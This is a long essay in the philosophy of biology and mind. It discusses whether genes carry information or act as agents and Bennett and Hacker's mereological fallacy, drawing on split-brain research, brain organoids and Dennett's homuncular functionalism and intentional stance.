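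Godfrey-Smith (2000) agreed with Maynard Smith that philosophers should work out what biologists commit themselves to when they describe genes as carrying information. In another paper that year, on genetic coding, he argued that genes code for the order of amino acids in a protein but not for any of the protein's later effects. Coding explains how a cell can put hundreds of amino acids in the right order by applying the same small set of rules at every step. No comparable set of rules leads from DNA bases to a long beak or a timid temperament, because the finished chain folds, interacts with other molecules and has effects that depend on what else is there.

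On this view, a gene can literally code for a chain of haemoglobin, but not for timidity. Dawkins can still say that there are genes "for" timidity, because he means only that they account for differences in timidity. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, the philosopher Philip Kitcher went further and dismissed all such talk as loose metaphor with no theoretical importance. That seems right about many popular remarks on blueprints. It is harder to believe about codons, because anyone who knows the code can work out the amino acids from the bases.

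The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray argued that other causes of development carry information in the same sense as genes do. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the young. Among eggs with similar genes, we can use the temperature to predict which will hatch as females. We can treat the genes as the signal and the temperature as a background condition, or the other way round, and Shannon's mathematics applies equally well in both cases.

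Maynard Smith could answer that selection didn't shape the weather to produce female turtles. But Griffiths replied in *Genetic Information* (2001) that many causes other than genes equally carry information based on selection. Aphids, for example, live on plant sap that lacks some amino acids they need. Bacteria inside their bodies make these amino acids, and mothers pass the bacteria on to their young. The mothers' way of passing them on presumably evolved because it helped the young to grow. By Maynard Smith's test, the bacteria should therefore carry information about how to build an aphid, as the mother's own DNA does.

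I don't think this argument shows that genes lack content. Half of a treasure map still has content when someone else holds the other half. But the argument does count against the idea that DNA holds the whole plan and everything else is just building material.

In *Inherited Representations Are Read in Development* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave a more demanding account. On his view, something inherited needs more than useful effects to carry information. Selection must have matched it to some feature of the environment, it must belong to a system whose function is to pass such information down the generations, and the developing organism must use it. DNA meets these conditions, and some other things that parents hand down might too, but a warm day does not.

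The snowshoe hare's coat turns white in winter, and shortening autumn days trigger the change. Hares that turned white at the wrong time were easier for predators to see, so over many generations the inherited response to day length came to match the usual arrival of snow. A young hare's body can combine this inherited information with the day length it detects. If the snow comes a month late, the hare is white against brown ground. On Shea's account, we can say that the hare inherited a message about when snow comes, and that the message was false that year.

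We can ask of any representation, including those in brains, whether a history like this is enough to give it content. If it is enough, genes literally carry information that can be wrong, though they are still the record and not its user. McGinn infers from the symbols in DNA that genes may have a kind of mind, but a printed recipe also contains symbols, and we don't infer that the paper has a mind.

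### When is it fair to treat something as an agent?

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that genetic instructions could also explain goals. As Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Mayr proposed that a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there, as when a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched. Okasha has doubts about the idea of a genetic program. But even if Mayr was right, the salmon would be the one pursuing the goal, and its DNA would only contain the instructions for reaching it.

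In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha examined when biologists are justified in treating an evolved thing as though it were an agent. Robert A. Wilson, in a review with the same title, reports that Okasha found three possible grounds: goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses to surroundings, and adaptations, which are traits that evolved because they were advantageous. The third ground justifies a biologist in saying that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, even though cactuses don't reason. Okasha was more suspicious of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among designs.

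Okasha also requires what he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring). He compares this with people, pointing out that if someone's aims conflict badly enough, and her actions keep defeating them, we can no longer say what she is trying to achieve. A biologist can ask what each trait is for separately, but saying what the whole animal is after assumes that its traits work together.

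An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves the ant, but its climbing serves the fluke, so no single goal explains both.

Okasha does not think that the animals in such explanations always have the goals attributed to them. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists say that these bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. In his view, the bee doesn't really want anything, but the description is a useful metaphor because it picks out a real pattern in the bee's traits.

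Genes have a weaker claim to pursuing goals than bees do. According to Wilson, Okasha says that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, so adaptations are the only remaining grounds for the claim. But some genes sometimes benefit at the expense of the whole organism, and looking at the genes then helps explain the organism's traits. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so that they make no sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer viable sperm than normal, which is bad for the fly. The trait evolved because it helps that X chromosome get into more of the next generation.

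### A variant in 90 per cent of the offspring

A simple calculation shows how this works. Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass one, chosen at random, to each offspring. A carrier of a rare variant usually has one copy of it, and so passes it to half of its offspring. Suppose that one such variant disrupts this process, so that carriers of both sexes pass it to 90 per cent of their offspring. Suppose also that the population is stable, so that a normal animal has two surviving offspring on average.

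If carriers are as fertile as the others, they have two offspring each, and an average of 1.8 of these have the variant. So one copy becomes 1.8 copies in a generation. If the variant reduces its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s*, each copy leaves 2 × 0.9 × (1 − *s*) copies. The variant spreads if this number is more than 1, which means *s* must be less than 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44 per cent.

| Cost to the carrier | Surviving offspring | Copies left by one copy, if half inherit it | Copies left by one copy, if 90 per cent inherit it |
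|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 30 per cent | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.26 |
| 44 per cent | 1.12 | 0.56 | About 1 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A variant that lowers its carriers' fitness by 30 per cent would soon disappear if half their offspring inherited it. The biased variant instead becomes 26 per cent more common in each generation while it is rare, and goes from one animal in a thousand to one in a hundred in about ten generations. If the bias occurred only in males, carriers would pass the variant to 70 per cent of their offspring on average, and it could spread only if it lowered fitness by less than about 29 per cent.

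The calculation uses the chance of inheriting the variant and the number of surviving offspring. Adding that the gene wants to spread changes none of the figures. We also don't need to know how the bias in inheritance comes about, whereas what people want makes a difference through what they believe and do.

But the phrase can help a biologist decide what to calculate next. If the variant "wants" to spread and this harms the animal, the biologist can ask what the other genes "want". With the 30 per cent loss of fertility, a carrier has 1.4 offspring, and a gene on another chromosome gets into half of them, so it leaves only 0.7 copies. A mutation on that other chromosome that stopped the bias and restored the animal's fertility would leave 1 copy. So we should expect selection to favour such mutations, and biologists have good reason to look for them. Okasha thinks that organisms usually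 suppress such conflicts very effectively, and that this is why we can so often treat an organism as having a single goal.

The phrase "wants to spread" can also mislead. Suppose a variant on the X chromosome made males father only daughters, and it spread through the whole population. The population would run out of males and die out, and the variant would disappear too. The coming extinction would not slow the variant's spread, although someone who took the phrase literally might expect the variant to hold back.

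### Two replies to Okasha

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), the biologist Andy Gardner says that Okasha paid too little attention to prediction. Scientists use point masses and infinitely distant light sources, which don't exist, and judge them by what they help to explain. Gardner thinks the idea of an agent is justified in the same way. Biologists often work out the best form of a trait and test their predictions against real organisms, and a trait can be best only relative to a goal. He also says that people are very good at solving problems about agents with goals, including logical problems that most people otherwise can't solve. This is a good reason for biologists to talk about what genes want, but it rests on how biologists think and doesn't show that genes want anything.

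Gardner also disagreed about what a gene is. For Dawkins, the selfish gene is a type that has copies in many bodies. Gardner thinks it is more natural to regard each physical piece of DNA as a miniature organism. Its agenda, he says, includes helping other pieces that may be copies of the same type, allowing for how likely that is, so a gene can be altruistic as well as selfish.

He relies on an observation by the biologist David Haig that the genes an animal gets from its father can have different interests from those it gets from its mother. Suppose a pup's mother will have her next pup by an unrelated male. If the first pup takes more milk, its chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points and the next pup's falls by 30. A piece of DNA from the mother has an even chance of having a copy in the next pup, so its expected loss is 15 points, which is more than the gain. A piece from the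 father has no copy in the next pup, so no loss offsets its gain. Selection can therefore favour a variant that makes pups take more milk only when they inherit it from their father.

This conflict can't be between types, because the same type may come from the mother in one pup and from the father in another. Here, asking whose interests are at stake does help, because the answer determines which copies the biologist should count. But it also changes the goal. Dawkins gives the gene the goal of making more copies of its type, while Gardner gives the piece of DNA the goal of its relatives' success. If a gene literally had a desire, something about the gene should settle which of these it wanted.

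Wilson questions Okasha's use of the requirement that agents be unified. Human beings tolerate a good deal of inner conflict and are still agents. If organisms can too, we could say that a plant tolerates the genes that make it male-sterile, and we would not have to treat those genes as agents. In the red fire ant, some workers kill queens that lack a gene variant the workers have. Biologists often describe the killing as the variant eliminating its rival, but Wilson points out that they could equally describe it as something the ants do.

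He also suspects that genes pass Okasha's test too easily, because the only purpose anyone attributes to them is to outcompete their alternatives. The variant in our example increased its own share of the offspring but reduced the number of offspring. We multiplied the two effects and got 1.26, and nobody would describe them as conflicting goals of the gene.

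## Why do some philosophers say that brains and their parts cannot think or know?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, second edition 2022) that it makes no sense to say that a brain or any part of one thinks, knows or wants anything. They were criticising eminent scientists such as Francis Crick, who had written of the brain believing things, and Antonio Damasio, who had written of its making decisions. Their argument applies even to neurons, although the case for saying that a neuron knows things is stronger than the case for a gene, since a neuron belongs to a creature that certainly knows things and could not know them without neurons.

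Bennett and Hacker called this mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for a part. They don't object to everyday remarks such as "My brain isn't working today". *The Brain, the Mind, and the Mereological Fallacy* (TIBORUSHBROOKE3, 2025) reports a talk in which Hacker compared such remarks to "My heart is broken", which only someone making a tasteless joke would take literally. Hacker also agrees that we can't think without a brain, but an aeroplane can't fly without its engines either, and it is the aeroplane that flies, not its engines.

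### From Aristotle to Kenny

Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, trace their objection back to Aristotle. Around 350 BC, he wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. He thought it better to say that a man does these things with his soul, which Bennett and Hacker compare to doing something with one's talents. By "soul" Aristotle meant the characteristic powers of a living thing, and a power isn't a part of an animal as a brain is. Bennett and Hacker therefore describe their own point only as related to his.

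Ludwig Wittgenstein came closer to their argument in section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, that it has sensations, sees or is blind. He included blindness as well as sight because his point is about whether such statements make sense, not whether they are true. *Situated Psychopathology* explains that a brain's inability to see doesn't make it blind, just as a sandwich is neither awake nor asleep.

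The philosopher Anthony Kenny named the mistake in his 1971 paper "The Homunculus Fallacy". A homunculus is a little man. The name best fits a theory that explains how a woman sees a tree by saying there is a picture of the tree in her head, since someone in there would then have to look at the picture. Kenny used the name more broadly. According to *Making up the Mind 7* (2008), he and Hacker mean the fallacy of giving parts of an organism properties that only the whole organism can sensibly have. Bennett and Hacker credit Kenny with the point but changed the name, because they found that neuroscientists would dismiss the little man as childish and then say that the brain thinks.

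Bennett and Hacker blame Descartes for the habit of saying that brains think and perceive. He attributed thinking and perceiving to an immaterial mind, and great neuroscientists of the early twentieth century, such as Charles Sherrington, still agreed with him. On this account, later neuroscientists gave up the immaterial mind but attributed its activities to the brain. This history may well explain why people talk as they do, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a claim that grew out of a mistake can still be true.

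### The argument step by step

Bennett and Hacker's main argument has roughly this form:

1. Certain kinds of behaviour are criteria for a psychological word, and this is part of what the word means.
2. So the word makes sense only when we apply it to something that we could intelligibly describe as behaving in those ways.
3. We can't intelligibly describe brains or their parts as behaving in those ways.
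4. So someone who says that a brain knows or wants something, in the ordinary sense of these words, says nothing that could be true or false.

A criterion, in this sense, is evidence that is part of a word's meaning. Groaning and clutching a leg are criteria for pain, because people learn the word "pain" partly by learning to apply it to someone who does such things. Brain scans provide a different kind of evidence. To discover that a brain region is active when people are in pain, researchers must already be able to tell who is in pain, and at first they have to rely on what people say and do.

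Bennett and Hacker agree that someone can be in pain without showing it, so their view differs from the behaviourism that psychologists gave up in the last century. Their principle also allows that a completely paralysed woman can know her own address, because she belongs to a kind of creature that we can intelligibly describe as telling someone an address. Oysters aren't creatures of that kind, and Bennett and Hacker say that it makes no sense to credit an oyster or a chair with thoughts.

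Bennett and Hacker use an example to argue against Dennett's suggestion that parts of a brain "sort of" believe things. A little girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it. Bennett and Hacker accept that she thinks the cat is there, but point out that no part of her brain can toddle over to the sofa or look baffled when there is no cat.

Strictly speaking, a fallacy is a bad argument, and "My brain knows the answer" isn't an argument. Smit and Hacker (2014) concede this in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*. They call such a sentence an "illicit predication", meaning that the speaker attaches a description to the wrong kind of thing, and add that it leads people into bad arguments.

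In *Explaining How the Mind Works*, Trigg and Kalish (2011) argue that one case for thinking brains confuses what thinking is with what has to happen in someone's brain for her to think. Its premises are that persons are things that can think, that thinking is information processing, and that brains process information. It seems to follow that brains can think, and so that a person might be a brain. But persons make promises, get married and break the law, and our ordinary notion of a brain is not of something that can do these things.

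### Knowledge, codes and maps

Bennett and Hacker treat knowledge as a complex set of abilities. An animal that knows where the water is can go there when it is thirsty, while one that doesn't know can at best find it by luck. They accept that the brain is the "vehicle" of such abilities, meaning that the animal would lack them without the right neural structures. A car can go a hundred miles an hour because of its engine, but the engine can't go that fast by itself. By the same reasoning, a scientist who finds the changes in a rat's brain that let it remember a maze has found what the rat's knowledge depends on, rather than the knowledge itself.

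This conflicts directly with Pinker's definition of knowing as storing usable information. The biologist J. Z. Young had written that brains contain knowledge and information just as books or computers can. Bennett and Hacker reply with the example of tree rings, which was also a problem for Pinker's definition. They argue that nobody has encoded facts about past years in the trunk, and that nobody has encoded in a brain the facts a scientist can work out from it.

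Hacker thinks the word "information" encourages the confusion. In the talk that TIBORUSHBROOKE3 describes, he said that if we measure information by improbability, as Shannon did, the odd word "Lillibulero" contains much more information than the sentence "The door is open". But a listener learns something only from the sentence. So a neuroscientist who measures the information in a nerve signal hasn't yet shown that the signal is a message.

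Bennett and Hacker's argument about codes is weaker. They say that a code is a system of conventions for encrypting a language, like Morse code, and that it exists only if the people who encode and those meant to decode agree on the conventions. Neurons don't agree on anything, so there is no neural code in this sense.

But by the same reasoning there would be no genetic code, since nobody agreed that UGA should be a stop signal. Geneticists can use the codon table to predict a protein and to say when a ribosome has made a mistake. They use "code" as a technical term. A neuroscientist could do the same if she stated the rules relating signals to what they stand for and said what would count as an error. Bennett and Hacker can fairly answer that Young was not doing this, because he compared brains with books.

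Bennett and Hacker are more convincing about maps. Neighbouring points in what a person sees mostly correspond to neighbouring patches of the visual cortex, a region at the back of the brain. Dennett concludes that the brain contains maps and uses them as maps. Bennett and Hacker reply that finding a mapping isn't the same as finding a map. A mapping is any rule that pairs the members of one set with those of another, so the tickets in a cloakroom map onto the coats. To use a map as a map, a traveller has to read it, understand how it projects the ground onto paper and find her way by it.

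Dennett says that whether these patterns function as images is an empirical question, and we can imagine a test. If a printer moves the towns on a paper map, walkers who use it get lost. Now suppose that surgeons could shuffle the cells of someone's visual cortex while preserving every connection and the timing of every signal. She would presumably see exactly as before. So the cells' connections matter to what she sees, but their layout doesn't matter in the way a map's layout matters to a walker. The connections might still carry information about where things are, in some sense that a scientist could define, but this would have little to do with maps.

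### Persons, bodies and aching legs

The philosopher John Searle, who thinks that consciousness is a property of the brain, doubts that the fallacy has anything to do with parts and wholes. He says that a brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person. He also argues that if the mistake were to credit a part with what belongs to a larger system, we could correct it by crediting the rest of the system, which he takes to be the body. But nobody says "My body thinks that it's Tuesday" either.

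Bennett and Hacker answer that the whole in question is the living human being. Jack's brain is part of Jack, just as a dog's brain is part of the dog. If we hesitate to call it part of a person, that is because we use "person" when we are interested in someone as a responsible agent and not in his anatomy. In 2006, when the United Kingdom was a member of the European Union, they offered the analogy that London was not a member but was still part of the United Kingdom.

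They also mock Searle's suggestion that human beings are embodied brains, saying that if he were a brain, he would weigh three pounds and be seven inches tall.

This is a good answer to Searle, but the argument is still incomplete, because parts often share the properties of their wholes. An aeroplane's engine doesn't fly, but a stomach digests food and so does the animal it belongs to. Bennett and Hacker accept this about stomachs. They also accept that some words for sensations apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. So they can't show that a brain doesn't think just by pointing out that it is part of an animal, and they need the point about behaviour as well.

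These philosophers have an explanation of why legs differ from brains. A man whose leg hurts can point to the place and rub it. But when someone asks where a woman decided to get married, the right answer is somewhere like "on the train", not "in her frontal lobes". We can say where she was when she made the decision, but we can't locate the decision in her body.

A man's leg can't groan or limp, but the man can, and his behaviour entitles us to say that his leg hurts. So a psychological word can apply to a part that can't behave, as long as the behaviour of the whole indicates that part. A critic can then ask whether anyone's behaviour ever shows that a particular part of their brain knows something. The best place to look for such behaviour is in split-brain patients.

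### Split-brain patients

A thick band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the experiments on these patients that Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others pioneered. In these experiments, the patient looks straight ahead while the experimenter briefly shows something to one side. The right hemisphere receives signals from the left side of the scene and controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives signals from the right side and controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

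Patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object from several with their left hand. A patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after "Texas" appeared on his left, and his comments showed that he had no idea why. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe what happens when "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw "dog" and draws a fire with his left hand, but never reports a hot dog.

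Sperry and Gazzaniga explained such results by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other can see, so the left hemisphere, which controls speech, has to make up a reason for what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker say this only redescribes the behaviour in misleading terms. Part of the result is explained by the cut fibres and by the dependence of different functions on different hemispheres. In their view, saying that a hemisphere knows or doesn't know something adds nothing to this explanation.

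These philosophers seem to be right about the simplest experiments. Suppose we know that signals from the picture reach only the right hemisphere, that speech depends on the left, and that surgeons have cut the main connection between the two. We can already predict that the patient won't name the picture and that his left hand may still find the object. Adding that the left hemisphere doesn't know what the picture was doesn't let us predict anything more.

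A harder case is a guessing game that MacKay and MacKay played with Joe. They showed him a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud what it was. His left hand then pointed up if the guess was too low and down if it was too high, until he said the right number. We can't predict from a diagram of the nerves alone which way the hand will point. We also have to suppose that something kept track of the digit, compared it with each guess and controlled the hand. De Haan and colleagues suggest that Joe himself may have known the digit but had trouble putting it into words, and that the game helped him find the right word. On that explanation, we would not need to say that his right hemisphere knew the answer and was helping the left.

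Bennett and Hacker could accept this second explanation, but they would have to say in what sense Joe knew the digit. Their account of children suggests an answer. A little girl may say that her father is a doctor without quite understanding what a doctor is. They allow that she believes it in an attenuated sense, since she meets some of the criteria for belief and fails others. Joe likewise met some of the criteria for knowing the digit when he responded with his left hand, and failed others when he first guessed. This answer is a little awkward, but it doesn't require a second knower inside Joe.

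Later experiments make the idea of two knowers harder to apply. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested a patient who was much better at matching a picture to a sample when the picture appeared on his left, and to a word when it appeared on his right. His score did not depend on whether he answered aloud, with his left hand or with his right, as it should have if each hemisphere had its own knowledge and its own means of expressing it.

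Pinto's group and others also found that patients could report, in words or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view and where it was. So the patients who said they had seen nothing may have meant that they couldn't tell what had appeared.

de Haan and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why the patients' responses stay so unified. Surgeons leave deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, and each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. One hemisphere might also cue the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. The reviewers report a consensus that the evidence can't yet settle whether such a patient is one conscious agent or two. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, have since concluded that automatic processes are split in these patients but conscious processes remain unified.

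This research might seem to count against Bennett and Hacker. Scientists used to say that the left hemisphere was blind to the left side of the scene, and new evidence persuaded many of them that this was too simple. If the claim were meaningless, evidence would have no bearing on it. But Bennett and Hacker can reply that the scientists discovered what patients can do, and that the claim about the hemisphere was a poor way of reporting it.

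The study by Bekir and colleagues gives some support to this reply. In one test, an experimenter held up fingers on one side and the patient had to say how many, with one chance in five of guessing correctly. In another, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and he had to show the corresponding spot on his other hand. Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected on a task if he beat chance when the signal and the response involved the same hemisphere but fell to chance when they involved different ones. Three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum showed disconnection. A fourth still had about a centimetre of it at the back. The researchers expected him to pass only the visual tests, but he showed no disconnection on any of the tests.

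They could define disconnection, make a prediction and find it wrong without asking what either hemisphere knew. But they also wrote that patients with a complete cut lack "awareness" of events in the opposite hemisphere, which shows how easily even careful scientists switch from describing connections in the brain to describing awareness.

### New meanings for old words

A neuroscientist may say that she never meant "know" or "decide" in the ordinary sense. Bennett and Hacker say they don't object in principle to people introducing new concepts. We could, for example, agree to call a brain conscious whenever it is in the state that accompanies its owner's consciousness. "Her brain is conscious" would then make sense, but it would add nothing to what we can already say.

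Bennett and Hacker think an extended meaning of a word should be useful. Physicists who modelled electricity on the flow of water got a mathematical theory that they could test. Bennett and Hacker see nothing comparable in Dennett's talk of what parts of a brain "sort of" believe. They also make fun of the linguist Noam Chomsky's term "cognizing", for people's relation to the principles of a universal grammar. As they describe it, someone who cognizes a principle can't state it, doesn't recognise it when told, never learned it and can't forget it. They add, "Apart from that, cognizing is just like knowing!" The joke is fair if Chomsky wanted to explain "cognizing" by its likeness to "knowing". But linguists might still find the concept useful, however little it resembles knowing.

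By allowing new meanings, Bennett and Hacker make their conclusion much narrower than it first appears. "The neuron decides" is senseless, on their view, only if the writer means "decides" as we mean it of jurors. A critic therefore has to show that she does mean this, perhaps by finding a place where she draws a conclusion that only the ordinary meaning would support. They try to do this for Young by pointing to his comparison with books, but they would have to do it again for each new author. (The philosopher Carrie Figdor denies that neuroscientists need a new meaning at all, since she thinks such words already apply to neurons literally.)

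### Brain tissue in a dish

A brain organoid is a small cluster of cells that scientists grow in a laboratory to mimic part of the human brain. In *The End of Personification*, van Till and Bunnik (2024) accused people of committing the mereological fallacy when they speak of organoids as possibly conscious. But an organoid isn't part of any animal. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* points out that the organoid is itself the whole being.

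In January 2025 the philosopher Matthew Owen, with Darren Hight and Anthony Hudetz, published a reply, *Human Brain Organoids and the Mereological Fallacy*. They argued that whether anyone is committing the fallacy depends on what consciousness is. One example is the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's theory that conscious states are brain processes. If Smart is right, scientists who reproduced those processes in an organoid would have produced consciousness and would be right to say so. Their other example is an Aristotelian view that consciousness is a capacity a subject exercises by using her brain. On this view, an organoid could be conscious only if it were a subject.

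Bennett and Hacker would presumably not accept this as a neutral way to put the question. They think a theory like Smart's misuses the word "conscious", so they would object to it before asking whether it was true.

Owen himself leans towards doubt. In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), he discusses a 2022 experiment in which Brett Kagan and colleagues taught a single layer of neurons to play a video game like ping-pong and described the cells' behaviour as sentient. Owen thinks we should take "sentient" to mean only that the cells adapted to stimuli. He says they learned in the same sense that a phone learns that he likes ski videos, or a vine learns to grow up a trellis.

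Scientists who study consciousness in people already know that they are dealing with a subject, and then look for the brain activity that goes with her experiences. With organoids, Owen (2020) observed in *cerebral organoids conscious subjects or zombies*, they know about the activity but have no other reason to think that there is a subject. Bennett and Hacker made much the same point about brain scans and pain.

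Others doubt that organoids are conscious but don't claim that the question is meaningless. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) appeal to the claim that consciousness depends on having a body. Most organoids receive no signals from sense organs and control no muscles. The neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik thinks that present organoids fall far short of real consciousness but that future ones may need careful ethical attention (Braingeneers, *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, 2025). These doubts rest on claims about what consciousness requires or what organoids can do, and new findings could change the doubters' minds.

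Organoids also help to show that Bennett and Hacker's argument depends most on its second step, the claim that psychological words make sense only for things that could behave in the right ways. An organoid is not part of an organism, but this step still rules out saying that it thinks, because it can't flinch, search or answer. The step also rules out saying that an oyster thinks, though an oyster is a whole animal. The third step is hard to dispute for a patch of cortex, but easier to dispute for a hemisphere that controls a hand, or for neurons that move a bat in a video game.

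Bennett and Hacker are right that we learn these words from behaviour, and that scientists need behaviour to find out what goes on in the brain when someone is in pain. But this shows only how we start using the words. Most children learn the word "hot" from things they can touch, yet physicists say that the centre of the sun, which nobody could touch, is literally hot. Bennett and Hacker could answer that physicists have a theory of temperature that covers both stoves and the sun, while nobody has a comparable theory of knowledge for both people and brain hemispheres. That is a good reason not to say yet that a hemisphere knows things. But scientists might one day produce such a theory, so anyone who gives this answer can no longer claim that no discovery could make it true that a hemisphere knows something.

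## Can a mind be explained by simpler and simpler inner agents?

Dennett thinks that scientists may explain a mind using inner agents that know and decide things, as long as they eliminate those agents from the explanation in the end. The usual objection is that inner agents lead to a regress. If a woman sees a tree because a little man in her head looks at a picture of it, we still have to explain how he sees the picture. Giving him a smaller picture and a smaller man inside his own head raises the same question again, so adding observers never explains how anyone sees.

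Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* finds the same problem in neuroscience. A researcher who uses nerve signals to work out what an animal is seeing is standing in for a being inside the brain that reads those signals. That being would need a brain of its own, with another such being inside it.

Descartes saw part of the problem. According to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014), he warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain looking at the image from the retina, but he suggested that the soul could look at it. The series of observers then ends with the soul, and nobody has explained how the soul sees.

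The regress objection is that an explanation is empty if it assumes the ability it was meant to explain. Bennett and Hacker object instead to using "knows" of something that can't know anything, and a theorist could avoid the regress and still make that mistake.

### Dividing the work

Dennett answered the regress in *Brainstorms* (1978). He argued that an inner agent is useless to a theorist only if it has the whole ability that needs explaining. So the theorist should replace one clever agent with a team of less capable ones, each doing part of the job, and then divide up their jobs in turn. Eventually the jobs are so simple that a mechanism can do them. William Lycan defended the same strategy and called it "homuncular functionalism".

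The table gives a very simple breakdown of how a woman recognises her aunt in a crowded station. Real brains and modern face-recognition programs are much messier.

| What does the job | The job | Intentional words | Could we drop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Recognise her aunt | Recognises, knows, remembers | No, because they explain why she waves and what she will say |
| A finder, a measurer, a store and a matcher | Pick out a face, measure it, keep records of familiar faces, choose the closest record | Finds, remembers, decides | Mostly. "Stores" can replace "remembers", and "selects" can replace "decides" |
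| Parts of the matcher | Subtract each measurement from the one on record, add up the differences, pick the smallest total | Works out, picks | Yes. The arithmetic says it all |
| A unit inside the part that picks | Switch on if the first of two signals is weaker than the second | Compares | Yes. We can describe the voltages |

Suppose the measurer gives 62 millimetres between the eyes, 51 for nose length and 48 for mouth width. The aunt's record is 63, 50 and 48, so the differences add up to 2. A neighbour's record is 58, 54 and 52, which gives a total of 11. The matcher selects the aunt's record because 2 is the smaller total and is below some limit, say 5. At the lowest level, one unit receives a weak signal for the 2 and a stronger one for the 11 and switches on, much as a pair of kitchen scales responds to two weights.

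No member of the team can recognise an aunt. The finder can't tell one face from another, and the store receives nothing from the eyes. If the team included a "recogniser" that received the face and reported whose it was, the theorist would have made no progress. Dennett compares using words like "recogniser" in a theory to taking out a loan, which the theorist repays by describing a mechanism.

The finder's job is the hardest to describe without intentional words. It responds to faces, but it might also respond to a cloud that looks like one. If we say only that its output rises when light falls in certain patterns, we leave out that responding to the cloud was a mistake. To call it a mistake, we have to say what the finder is for. We also have to say what the unit at the bottom is for if we call it faulty when it switches on for the stronger signal. So we can drop the words for knowing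 and deciding, but we still need words for functions.

Nizami argues that neither Dennett nor the psychologist Fred Attneave, an earlier defender of inner agents, gets rid of the homunculus. But he assumes that a homunculus must have another one inside its brain, which Dennett denies. For example, the matcher has one part that subtracts and another that adds, and neither is a smaller matcher. A critic can still say that matching three measurements is easy compared with understanding a joke. Dennett has described a way of explaining abilities, but someone still has to apply it to each one.

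When this kind of explanation works, though, it conflicts less with Bennett and Hacker's view than it seems to. It shows how a woman could recognise her aunt even though no part of her recognises anyone. The explanation doesn't require the matcher to decide in the sense that she decides whether to wave.

### The intentional stance

Dennett has a more general account of when intentional words are worth using. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, and a chess program shows the difference.

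Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a chess program's next move from the voltages in the computer and the laws of physics. In practice, nobody could finish the calculation. Someone who takes the design stance reads the code and assumes that it works as its programmers intended, which is much quicker. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the program as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and looks for the best move. They can predict that the program will take a queen its opponent has left undefended, without having seen a line of the code.

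Each of these shortcuts has its own risks. If a chip overheats, an engineer will have to go back to physics. A shortcut may also be no help. If we say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, we can predict no more than we could from knowing what it is designed to do.

With people, the intentional stance lets us pick out things that we could not easily pick out otherwise. Many people believe that human beings have landed on the moon. As Balderas Rosas explains, this belief is compatible with many different brain states, even in one person at different times. A neuroscientist who had only a list of those states might never notice what these people have in common.

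Dennett says that beliefs are objective, although we have to adopt the intentional stance to recognise them. He rejects the view, which philosophers often attribute to him, that beliefs are useful fictions. On his account, whether a neuron decides depends largely on whether treating it as a rational agent reveals a reliable pattern in its behaviour that we would otherwise miss. This makes the question one for experiments and allows the answer to be a matter of degree, but Bennett and Hacker deny both claims.

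Balderas Rosas presents their disagreement as a dilemma for Dennett. If he attributes beliefs to parts of the brain, he commits the mereological fallacy, and if he doesn't, he can't apply the intentional stance to them. She responds by looking at how the intentional and design stances work together. In artificial intelligence research, for instance, a designer describes the task in intentional terms and then divides it among simpler parts. We can read "the matcher decides whose face it is" as a description of what has to be done, given before anyone has worked out what will do it.

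### What parts of a brain "sort of" believe

Dennett (2007) went further in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, his reply to Bennett and Hacker. He said it was an empirical fact that processes in parts of our brains are strikingly like guessing, deciding and believing. He agreed that no part of a brain has a fully fledged belief. But he thought part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor.

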